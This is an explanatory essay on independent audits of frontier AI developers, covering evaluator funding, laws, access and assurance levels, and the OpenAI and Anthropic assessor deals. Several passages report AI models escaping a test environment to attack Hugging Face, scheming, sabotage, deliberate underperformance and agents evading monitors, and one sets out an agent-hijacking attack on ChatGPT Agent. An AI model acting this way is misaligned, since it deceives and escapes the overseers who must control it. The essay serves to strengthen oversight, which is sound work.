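METR is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reports, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

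Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A rule against taking company money does not cover donors, friends or former colleagues who have a stake in a developer. METR can answer such critics better by publishing who its donors are and what interests they hold.

METR also depends on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know, explicitly or implicitly, "that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They also said that they stood by the findings and that nothing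 else important to their conclusions had been removed. But even an evaluator that takes no money from developers has to consider whether they will invite it again, and random assignment would reduce that pressure more than a larger endowment would.

Anthropic pays for its arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic justified paying directly by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. That partnership may be a larger conflict of interest than the payment.

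Suppose an evaluation contract is worth 10 units to a consulting firm and its other business with the developer is worth 100. If a harsh report makes the developer 10% less likely to renew each, the firm expects to lose 1 unit in evaluation fees and 10 in other business. A regulator who looked only at the evaluation fee would miss most of the firm's incentive to be lenient. These figures are invented, but the evidence on credit ratings also shows that bias grew with the business at stake.

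ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other AI developers and that Anthropic will use other evaluators. A firm with several clients is hurt less by losing one. But if it sells consulting to all of them, it may want to avoid an industry reputation for being difficult.

Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices, infrastructure and workspace. Evaluators commonly need this kind of help because running a large model thousands of times is expensive and an unreleased model may exist only on the developer's machines. This help gives the developer some control over how many experiments the evaluator can run, so the contract should fix the amount of computing power before anyone knows the results.

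Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is a more awkward case. OpenAI named it as one of four assessors in November, but ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that might still want to sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

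These ties are all public, but OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath at first was not. The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, in 2024. A contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, o3 solved 25.2% of the problems when earlier models had solved no more than 2%, and OpenAI had had access to many of the problems and solutions. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems that OpenAI had not seen. The score may well have been right, but readers in December 2024 did not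 know about the conflict of interest and so could not allow for it.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on fees or donors, but politics can still affect their access to models. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that in the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute could again test them early. The block had excluded the institute for political reasons, though its competence was not in doubt.

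### Rules on conflicts of interest

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent". AFP quotes its minimum conditions, which are that the most advanced developers should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment or reward may depend on what the evaluator finds. According to Reuters, the researchers also demanded independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 people had signed by October.

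These conditions allow developers to pay evaluators. They would permit a flat fee from Anthropic to Faculty, but not the joint business group, unless one could argue that it is insignificant. Transluce's unpaid pilot seems to satisfy them. Whether Goodfire does depends on how much other work it does for OpenAI. The published conditions do not mention takeover offers. They also do not address the hope of another invitation, which is a kind of reward that could easily depend on the findings.

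OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period is a wait before someone may move between the assessor's side and the company's, for example before an assessor takes a job at the company. Without one, an assessor can use the evaluation to impress a future employer. The length matters because a three-month wait would hardly affect a person's plans, while a two-year wait might. The rule also needs to cover people who leave the company to become assessors, since they may end up judging decisions they helped to make.

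Some restrictions that protect a developer's secrets make the evaluator less independent. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed whether to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator with few staff would then depend on a single company. Gujarat's rules limited how long a firm could keep a client in order to prevent such dependence.

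### What the law requires

No American federal statute requires a developer to give an evaluator access. The European Union comes closest to requiring this, and some American states have passed laws that require developers to publish information or that prepare for outside verification.

| Instrument | What it requires, and of whom | From when | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it and make the most capable general-purpose models must have qualified independent evaluators test them, with two exceptions | Underlying legal duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk, without sensitive details |
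| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that states how far outside evaluators took part | January 2026 | Both documents, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | January 2027 | The framework, with redactions |
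| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state framework for independent verification organisations, and a state register of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 | The register of auditors |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed undertake voluntarily to use an independent auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | Whatever each company and its evaluator agree to publish |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would establish independent verification organisations nationally | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

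The EU Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way. A company that signs can skip the outside test if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched early and properly and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. When there is an outside test, the company appoints the evaluator, as the factories did in Gujarat. Europe's regulators receive much fuller reports than the public does, so the Code narrows the information gap more for them than for customers or rivals.

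SB 53 lets a developer use no outside evaluators, but the developer must say so in the report it publishes with the model. This rule may work better than it looks, because outsiders who read that there were no evaluators don't have to wonder whether the developer is hiding an evaluator's findings. California also receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models in internal use, but the public sees neither.

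California's two newer laws and the FRONTIER Act rest on a different idea, which the nonprofit Fathom proposed in June 2025. A government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped to draft. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, members would have to reintroduce it in the next one. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards such organisations.

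Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and begin "rubber-stamping stuff". He is probably right about the danger, but licensing alone won't remove it. Gujarat's auditors had to meet minimum qualifications and could lose their licences, yet nearly a third of their audits under the old system contained a false reading. If developers can choose among licensed evaluators, the evaluators will compete for developers' approval. The regulator would need to assign evaluators to developers, or at least repeat some of their tests and withdraw licences when the results don't match.

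Financial auditing offers a partial model. After accounting scandals in 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of auditors, although three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of it. Any similar supervisor for AI would need to know who the auditors are, and California can at least get that information from its register.

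Anthropic backed the California bills in August, and OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements for independent technical assessments. A developer may sincerely want its rivals to face the same inspections, since a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of being the only careful company. It may also expect little trouble from inspectors it helps to select.

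President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters notes that the text doesn't explain how to conduct the reviews, and TVN24 notes that it includes no means of enforcement. A company could comply by hiring a friendly firm for a short visit and publishing a paragraph. The Accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors.

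### Voluntary or compulsory

Supporters of voluntary arrangements can point to their speed. Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic named Accenture six days later. OpenAI had agreements with four assessors by mid-November. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but developers don't have to comply until January 2027. Models can become outdated within months, so this delay is a serious drawback of legislation.

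Voluntary work also gives evaluators time to develop their methods before a legislature prescribes them. A law that required today's question sets could leave everyone testing for the wrong things in three years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessment as relatively young, with few organisations able to do it rigorously and securely. Its members want different things from assessments, and assessors design their studies differently. The Forum represents the companies being evaluated, but the evaluators' own accounts support it on this point.

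Cooperation can produce good technical results too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American government's testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They found two new security flaws, which they first thought an attacker could not use. They later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the attack succeeded about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. Early access had helped the testers understand how the product worked. However, OpenAI had strong reason to want these flaws found, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat an evaluator who concluded that its managers had broken a promise.

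A company that has invited its evaluators may also speak more freely than one that expects every document to reach a regulator or a hostile lawyer. This argument for voluntary access has some force, but recent events at OpenAI weaken it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't settle who is right. But employees who are unsure whether it is safe to talk to evaluators may prefer to say nothing, and a voluntary agreement between their employer and an evaluator gives them no legal protection.

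A developer can also give less access than it voluntarily promised. Altman pledged in September to give evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says the access it obtained in November is not comparable, although it expects a broader assessment in 2027. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI cited the Accord to justify the pilots and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The company broke no law by offering less, and the evaluators could only accept or decline the offer.

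Governments can also put pressure on a developer without passing a law. According to Tech Brew, federal officials were approving access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" during its preview in the summer of 2026, under a nominally voluntary review. A developer that needs the government's goodwill can hardly refuse. But nobody outside the process can read the criteria or challenge a decision, so this sort of compulsion informs only one government.

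The main advantages of a mandate are that the developer cannot opt out and that the law can stop it from choosing its evaluator. A mandate may also yield more exact information. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on how certifiers report quality, compares two American labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label states how much energy the product uses and the expected cost of that energy. The same pattern would be natural in AI, because a mediocre developer may volunteer for a test it expects to pass but has little reason to volunteer for one that will show exactly how well it performs.

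Making audits mandatory also has drawbacks. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". If every large developer suddenly needed an audit, many would hire whoever was available, and some new firms would sell cheap reports like those in Gujarat. Developers under investigation also tend to hand over only what the law requires.

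The evidence from Gujarat suggests starting with compulsory rules on who chooses and pays the evaluator. Audits there were already mandatory but mostly useless, and they improved when the factories lost control over who did the work and who paid for it. A law could therefore require developers to pay into a common fund and accept an assigned evaluator, while leaving the choice of tests to the evaluators as their methods improve. Random assignment would have to allow for specialised knowledge, since an expert on biological weapons can't replace one on cyberattacks. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator over a specific conflict of interest, but should not choose the replacement. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, and rotation among several evaluators would also reduce that risk.

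Developers could set up much of this themselves while they wait for legislation. They could pay into a fund whose trustees none of them controls, and let the trustees choose each company's evaluator. METR's pilot allowed a developer to withdraw silently. Developers in the fund could also leave, but they could agree in advance to announce it, so that customers and rivals would at least know which company had left.

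## Setting the question and obtaining enough access

An evaluator that the developer neither chose nor pays can still learn little if it asks for the wrong records. It should decide which claim to check before negotiating access, because different claims need different evidence. Nobody could check a claim such as "our models behave responsibly", since it isn't clear what would show it to be false.

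METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes separate assessments of alignment, control and the acceleration of research. To assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue aims their developer didn't intend, METR wants to analyse past incidents and examine whether training may have hidden evidence of something worse. To assess control, meaning whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, an evaluator has to study the monitoring and probably try to get past it. To measure acceleration at Anthropic, METR used staffing figures, computing budgets and surveys. An evaluator with only that evidence couldn't determine whether a model had ever tried to deceive its users.

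Developers seem to accept the general point. In guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI says the most useful reports specify which claim the test was set up to check. The Frontier Model Forum has noted that assessments vary widely, so writing the claim down first also lets readers see which kind of assessment the evaluator did.

### Making a claim precise

According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will assess four claims during its four months at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

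The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is more precise than most, but an evaluator would still have to define several of its terms.

"Internal use" could mean only the work that models do for OpenAI's staff, or it could also include the tests that staff run on the models. The July attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment, according to AFP's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. Since Apollo has a separate claim about tests, this attack, the best-known incident of the year, might not count against the claim about internal use.

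"Subversion" is also hard to define. An agent that deletes a log file may be concealing what it did or freeing disk space. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. The failures appeared during limited internal use and led the company to suspend access to the model. Depending on how "subversion" is defined, they could already make the claim false.

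A checkable version might be, "Between 1 September and 30 November, no agent running on any of these five models tried, successfully or not, to disable, evade or mislead OpenAI's monitoring while working for staff." This wording is invented, but an evaluator can see from it what to request: three months of session records for the five models, the monitoring system's settings, and a list of the agents' permissions.

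A developer could also narrow a claim until it is true but uninteresting, for example by leaving out the one model that caused trouble. The evaluator should therefore define subversion itself, before it sees the records, to avoid the temptation to exclude awkward cases.

### Access levels

The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define this in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, based on how much of the model evaluators can inspect, how much they are told about it, and how long they have.

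| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Give basic assurance and find some vulnerabilities |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial | Draw out capabilities and find vulnerabilities in a more targeted way |
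| AL3 | White-box: full internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Probably make the most accurate assessment of risk |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the result.

Deeper access helps because sampling a model's answers can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator might never see it in a week of black-box testing. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, the evaluator could check how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. More access can also help evaluators correct false alarms, since they can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and find out whether the model or the test was at fault.

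Charnock and colleagues think AL1 corresponds to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. These names could confuse a buyer, because a developer that promises best-practice access would be offering the lowest of the three levels. The European Union has not adopted the scheme, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change.

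Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use a model's probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and that a version of a model without refusals could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators that work for several companies could also unintentionally pass ideas between them. Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, records of which files a visitor opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. A developer can also let evaluators run certain analyses of a model's internals through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy of the model.

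Charnock and colleagues think these measures would probably be enough. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for assessments. This second argument is weak because those assessments involved limited access, so volunteering for them is little evidence of what companies would gain or lose from AL3.

### Assurance levels

Even full access to a model would not settle Apollo's claim about internal use, because the claim is about past events inside a company. The three access levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator at AL3 could study all of a model's internals and still not know what the model did on a particular day.

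The four AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues fit it better. They describe how much an outsider can conclude from an audit and how much the outsider still has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could say about subversion in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | "We found no attempt in the records we were given" |
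| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | "We also checked how the company makes and keeps those records" |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | "We tested most of the ways in which the records could be incomplete" |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, by methods that would withstand deception | "The company did not hide an attempt from us" |

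The statements in the last column are illustrations, not wording from the paper. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, so the strongest statement an outsider could get about Apollo's claim for now is one like the AAL-2 example, which would still rest partly on trust in OpenAI.

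Their levels also show that an audit result can expire. Companies constantly change their models, software and monitoring, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. If Apollo finished its work in March and OpenAI gave its agents wider permissions in April, the finding about internal use would still be true of the period before the change but would be a poor guide to the period after it.

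### What each kind of evidence would show

#### The public model

If Apollo could test only the models on sale, it could put a model in an invented situation where deceiving its operators would help it complete a task, and count how often it deceived them. Apollo has done such work for years. Its *Scheming research* lists a study from December 2024 in which several of six leading models were capable of scheming when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, for deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier models.

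Such tests could show that a model is inclined to subversion, which would be a reason to doubt the claim. But they can't show whether any attempt took place inside OpenAI, where staff may use unreleased models with more tools and fewer restrictions. Charnock and colleagues add that the safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model would do, and that query limits may leave an evaluator with too few results to draw statistical conclusions.

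#### Unreleased checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. With checkpoints, Apollo could test the models that staff used, assuming that OpenAI supplies the right ones. It could also compare early and late copies to see when a bad tendency appeared or vanished. If a tendency vanished just after OpenAI trained the model against it, the model might have lost it or learned to hide it, so Apollo would need to know what OpenAI changed. Apollo's first-stage access includes records of such interventions.

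Evaluators had access to some unreleased material before they were embedded with developers. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The raw reasoning can show whether a model refused a task, failed at it, or underperformed on purpose.

Checkpoints have the same basic weakness as public models because the evaluator still has to imagine the situations in which a model might misbehave. OpenAI's existing pre-release tests missed the failures it later saw in its long-running model. The company found them when its staff used the model, and only then built tests for them. An outside evaluator with a few months might easily miss them too.

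#### Internal logs

Only records of internal use provide direct evidence about the claim. Logs could show what the agents did, what they wrote while reasoning, and what the monitoring system flagged. One clear attempt would disprove the claim.

Proving the claim true is much harder. Suppose OpenAI's agents had completed a million sessions, and Apollo read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and found nothing. Apollo still could not confidently rule out about 1,000 attempts, because a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If there had been only ten attempts, Apollo would have to read about 260,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes a session, this would take six people more than three years. These numbers are invented, but the job is unlikely to be easy with the real ones.

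Apollo will therefore have to rely on software to pick out suspicious sessions. In its account of the first stage, OpenAI promises access to its monitoring systems and to "flagged behaviors", which helps only if the monitor flags the right sessions. Apollo could test the monitor by planting examples of subversion and counting how many it flags. Apollo also needs some unflagged sessions, which the published list does not mention, because finding no subversion in the flagged sessions would be weak evidence if the monitor were poor.

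The claim about internal use therefore depends on Apollo's other claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If a model can plan without leaving readable traces, the absence of suspicious reasoning in the logs is weak evidence that it behaved well. Apollo should find out how well the monitoring works before treating a lack of findings as reassuring.

#### Staff interviews

Staff can tell evaluators where the logs are incomplete. An engineer might know that one team switched off monitoring because it slowed their work, or that everyone treated a strange event in September as a software bug. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR how employees help evaluators: "They tell you what you're missing."

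Interviews are a poor way to estimate how often something happened, since people forget things and can't report what they never noticed. If a model hid what it was doing, its users would sincerely say it had behaved well. Interviews are most useful when they lead the evaluator to records it didn't know to ask for, so the evaluator should hold some interviews early enough to follow up. OpenAI's terms restrict what Apollo can publish from these interviews unless Apollo can confirm the information.

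### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given METR employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third have access like an employee's. Evaluators above the first tier also have better publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

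OpenAI named its four assessors a month later, on 16 November. It set different terms for each.

| Evaluator | People and time | What it can see | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal systems, roughly as the company's own risk assessment teams see them, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Risks, incidents and the company's practices |
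| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Four claims about subversion |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase limited to one training run | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
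| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers on site | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The internal workings of models during training |

The arrangements differ most in who decides what to look at. METR's staff at Anthropic can presumably follow a lead from one internal system to another without a new agreement. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If Transluce objects, it can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's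 board.

Developers also differ in how freely evaluators can talk to their staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

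But METR's advantage at Anthropic does not extend to every question. Its six people have to cover the whole company's risks, incidents and practices. Apollo's six have four months to check four claims, or about six person-months per claim if they divide their time equally. For the two claims about training and testing, Apollo may get most of what it needs from models, training data and test results. The restrictions are a bigger obstacle to checking the claim about internal use, because the important evidence may be a log that nobody has thought to mention.

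Anthropic's exclusions also matter more for some questions than for others. METR hardly needs customer data to study how Anthropic's own staff use Claude. But a model's architecture could greatly affect whether subversive reasoning would be detectable, since some designs may make reasoning harder to read. METR would need at least enough detail about the architecture to know whether it had this effect.

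### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say OpenAI's November terms are far from the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman pledged in September. The assessors can't read internal Slack messages, and Von Arx says only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called METR's project extremely narrow, though he also thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the project is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

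Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the terms with METR's standard from October. METR wanted evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models to have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism on this point is based on published terms.

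OpenAI replied by pointing to the lack of standards and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims being assessed.

Ahmad's answer has some merit. An evaluator with a narrow question doesn't need to read everything, and a well-chosen set of records is better than a company login and no time to use it. The lack of standards is a less convincing excuse. Altman compared evaluators with employees in his pledge, and OpenAI already knows what its employees can see. Anthropic had also put a version of the idea into practice a month earlier. It would be reasonable for OpenAI to start small, but it should then say when the promised access will begin. So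 far, OpenAI and Transluce have agreed only that they intend to hold a longer assessment with broader access, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027.

A more basic gap is that, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This was the main job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. More access to models would not fix this. Someone would have to ask whether OpenAI follows them, and then request minutes, approvals and incident records.

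### Whether staff feel free to talk

Permission to interview employees is worth less if they are afraid of the consequences of speaking. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on monitoring its models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that all three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

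OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A research executive told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The three published a letter the next day. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had discussed their contact with outside groups with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's newer, harder-to-monitor model designs. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had told an executive about it. Balesni said on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

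Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a written rule that people had routinely ignored. Either way, an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may be cautious and tell Apollo only what it can already read in the documents.

OpenAI's list of approved interviewees could make the people on it more willing to talk, because they know the company has agreed to the conversation. It doesn't help an employee who isn't on the list and has seen something alarming. That employee would have to approach Apollo knowing that Apollo must then involve OpenAI, so the people who most need confidentiality are the least likely to come forward.

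A developer could reduce the problem with a written rule listing which information staff may share with a named evaluator and protecting them from punishment for sharing it. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews. The letter included a request that OpenAI not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning its work with outside auditors. The November agreements show that OpenAI has not abandoned that work, but they don't show whether staff will speak openly.

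### Signs of inadequate access

A short period of access is the easiest warning sign to spot. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the longest evaluations in their scheme last more than 20 working days. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack first got two days at OpenAI's offices and was invited back twice, for a total of six days. A short period may be enough to repeat a standard test, but an evaluator who finds something unexpected needs time to request more records and study them. Longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release, so the evaluator should be able to explain what it would do with the extra weeks.

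An approved list of interviewees is a problem even when the developer draws it up in good faith. Suppose that five of 100 researchers saw a model evade its monitor. If an evaluator interviews ten of the 100 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is about 42%. If managers choose the ten people who can best explain the monitoring system, the chance could be much lower. Letting any of the 100 contact the evaluator privately could work better than either method, because the five already know what they saw.

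When the developer sets the scope, an evaluator should ask what happens if the evidence leads outside it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge and to choose their own measures. METR might find that an unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest training run began in an earlier model. It would then need records from the earlier run, but the November terms do not guarantee access to them.

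The last sign is that the evaluators have too few people for the amount of material. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood had so much to read after the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Anthropic is open to this criticism too. It compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up.

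More people would help, but no affordable team could read everything. An evaluator that relies on AI to do the reading should check a random sample of the AI's output by hand, then report how often the AI was wrong and how much of the material a person read. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Apollo does the same, outsiders could see whether it asked for unflagged sessions and whether OpenAI handed them over.

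## Checking a secret system without revealing it

An evaluator can get every record it asked for and still test the wrong model. Evaluators usually send questions to a model on the developer's computers and read the answers, so they can't see which model wrote them. A developer could direct them to a more cautious version than the one its customers or staff use. It could also let them test the right model and then change it afterward.

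An evaluator could test the model on its own computers if it had a copy, but developers rarely hand over a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run it. The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train the model on the answers. Both sides need a way to show that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer.

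### Commitments

The easiest method is a cryptographic commitment, in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model so that a later swap can be detected. A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string, or to work out the model's weights from the string.

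Suppose a developer publishes a model's fingerprint on 1 March, and an evaluator tests the model that month. In June the model causes an accident, and investigators obtain the weights. If the fingerprint of those weights doesn't match the published one, the developer has either changed the model or handed over the wrong file. If it matches, the investigators have the model the developer committed to, but they still don't know whether the evaluator's questions went to that model in March.

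An evaluator can also commit to its questions and scoring rules before a test and reveal them afterwards, which proves that it didn't change them after seeing the results. If the content is short or predictable, the evaluator needs to add a long random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could work out a whole-number score between 0 and 100 by computing all 101 possible fingerprints and finding the one that matched.

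Hashing is routine, takes little computation, and doesn't require either side to trust a third party. Deciding what to fingerprint is harder. Developers often update their models, and a new fingerprint doesn't show whether the developer corrected a small fault or replaced the whole model. Behaviour also depends on a model's instructions, filters and tools, none of which are in the weights. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that governments consider a broader rule requiring developers to commit every checkpoint, its training data and the software around the model to at least one independent body. A developer would then have trouble inventing a model's history after an accident. But if it left out an awkward checkpoint at the start, the independent body might never know.

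### Secure enclaves

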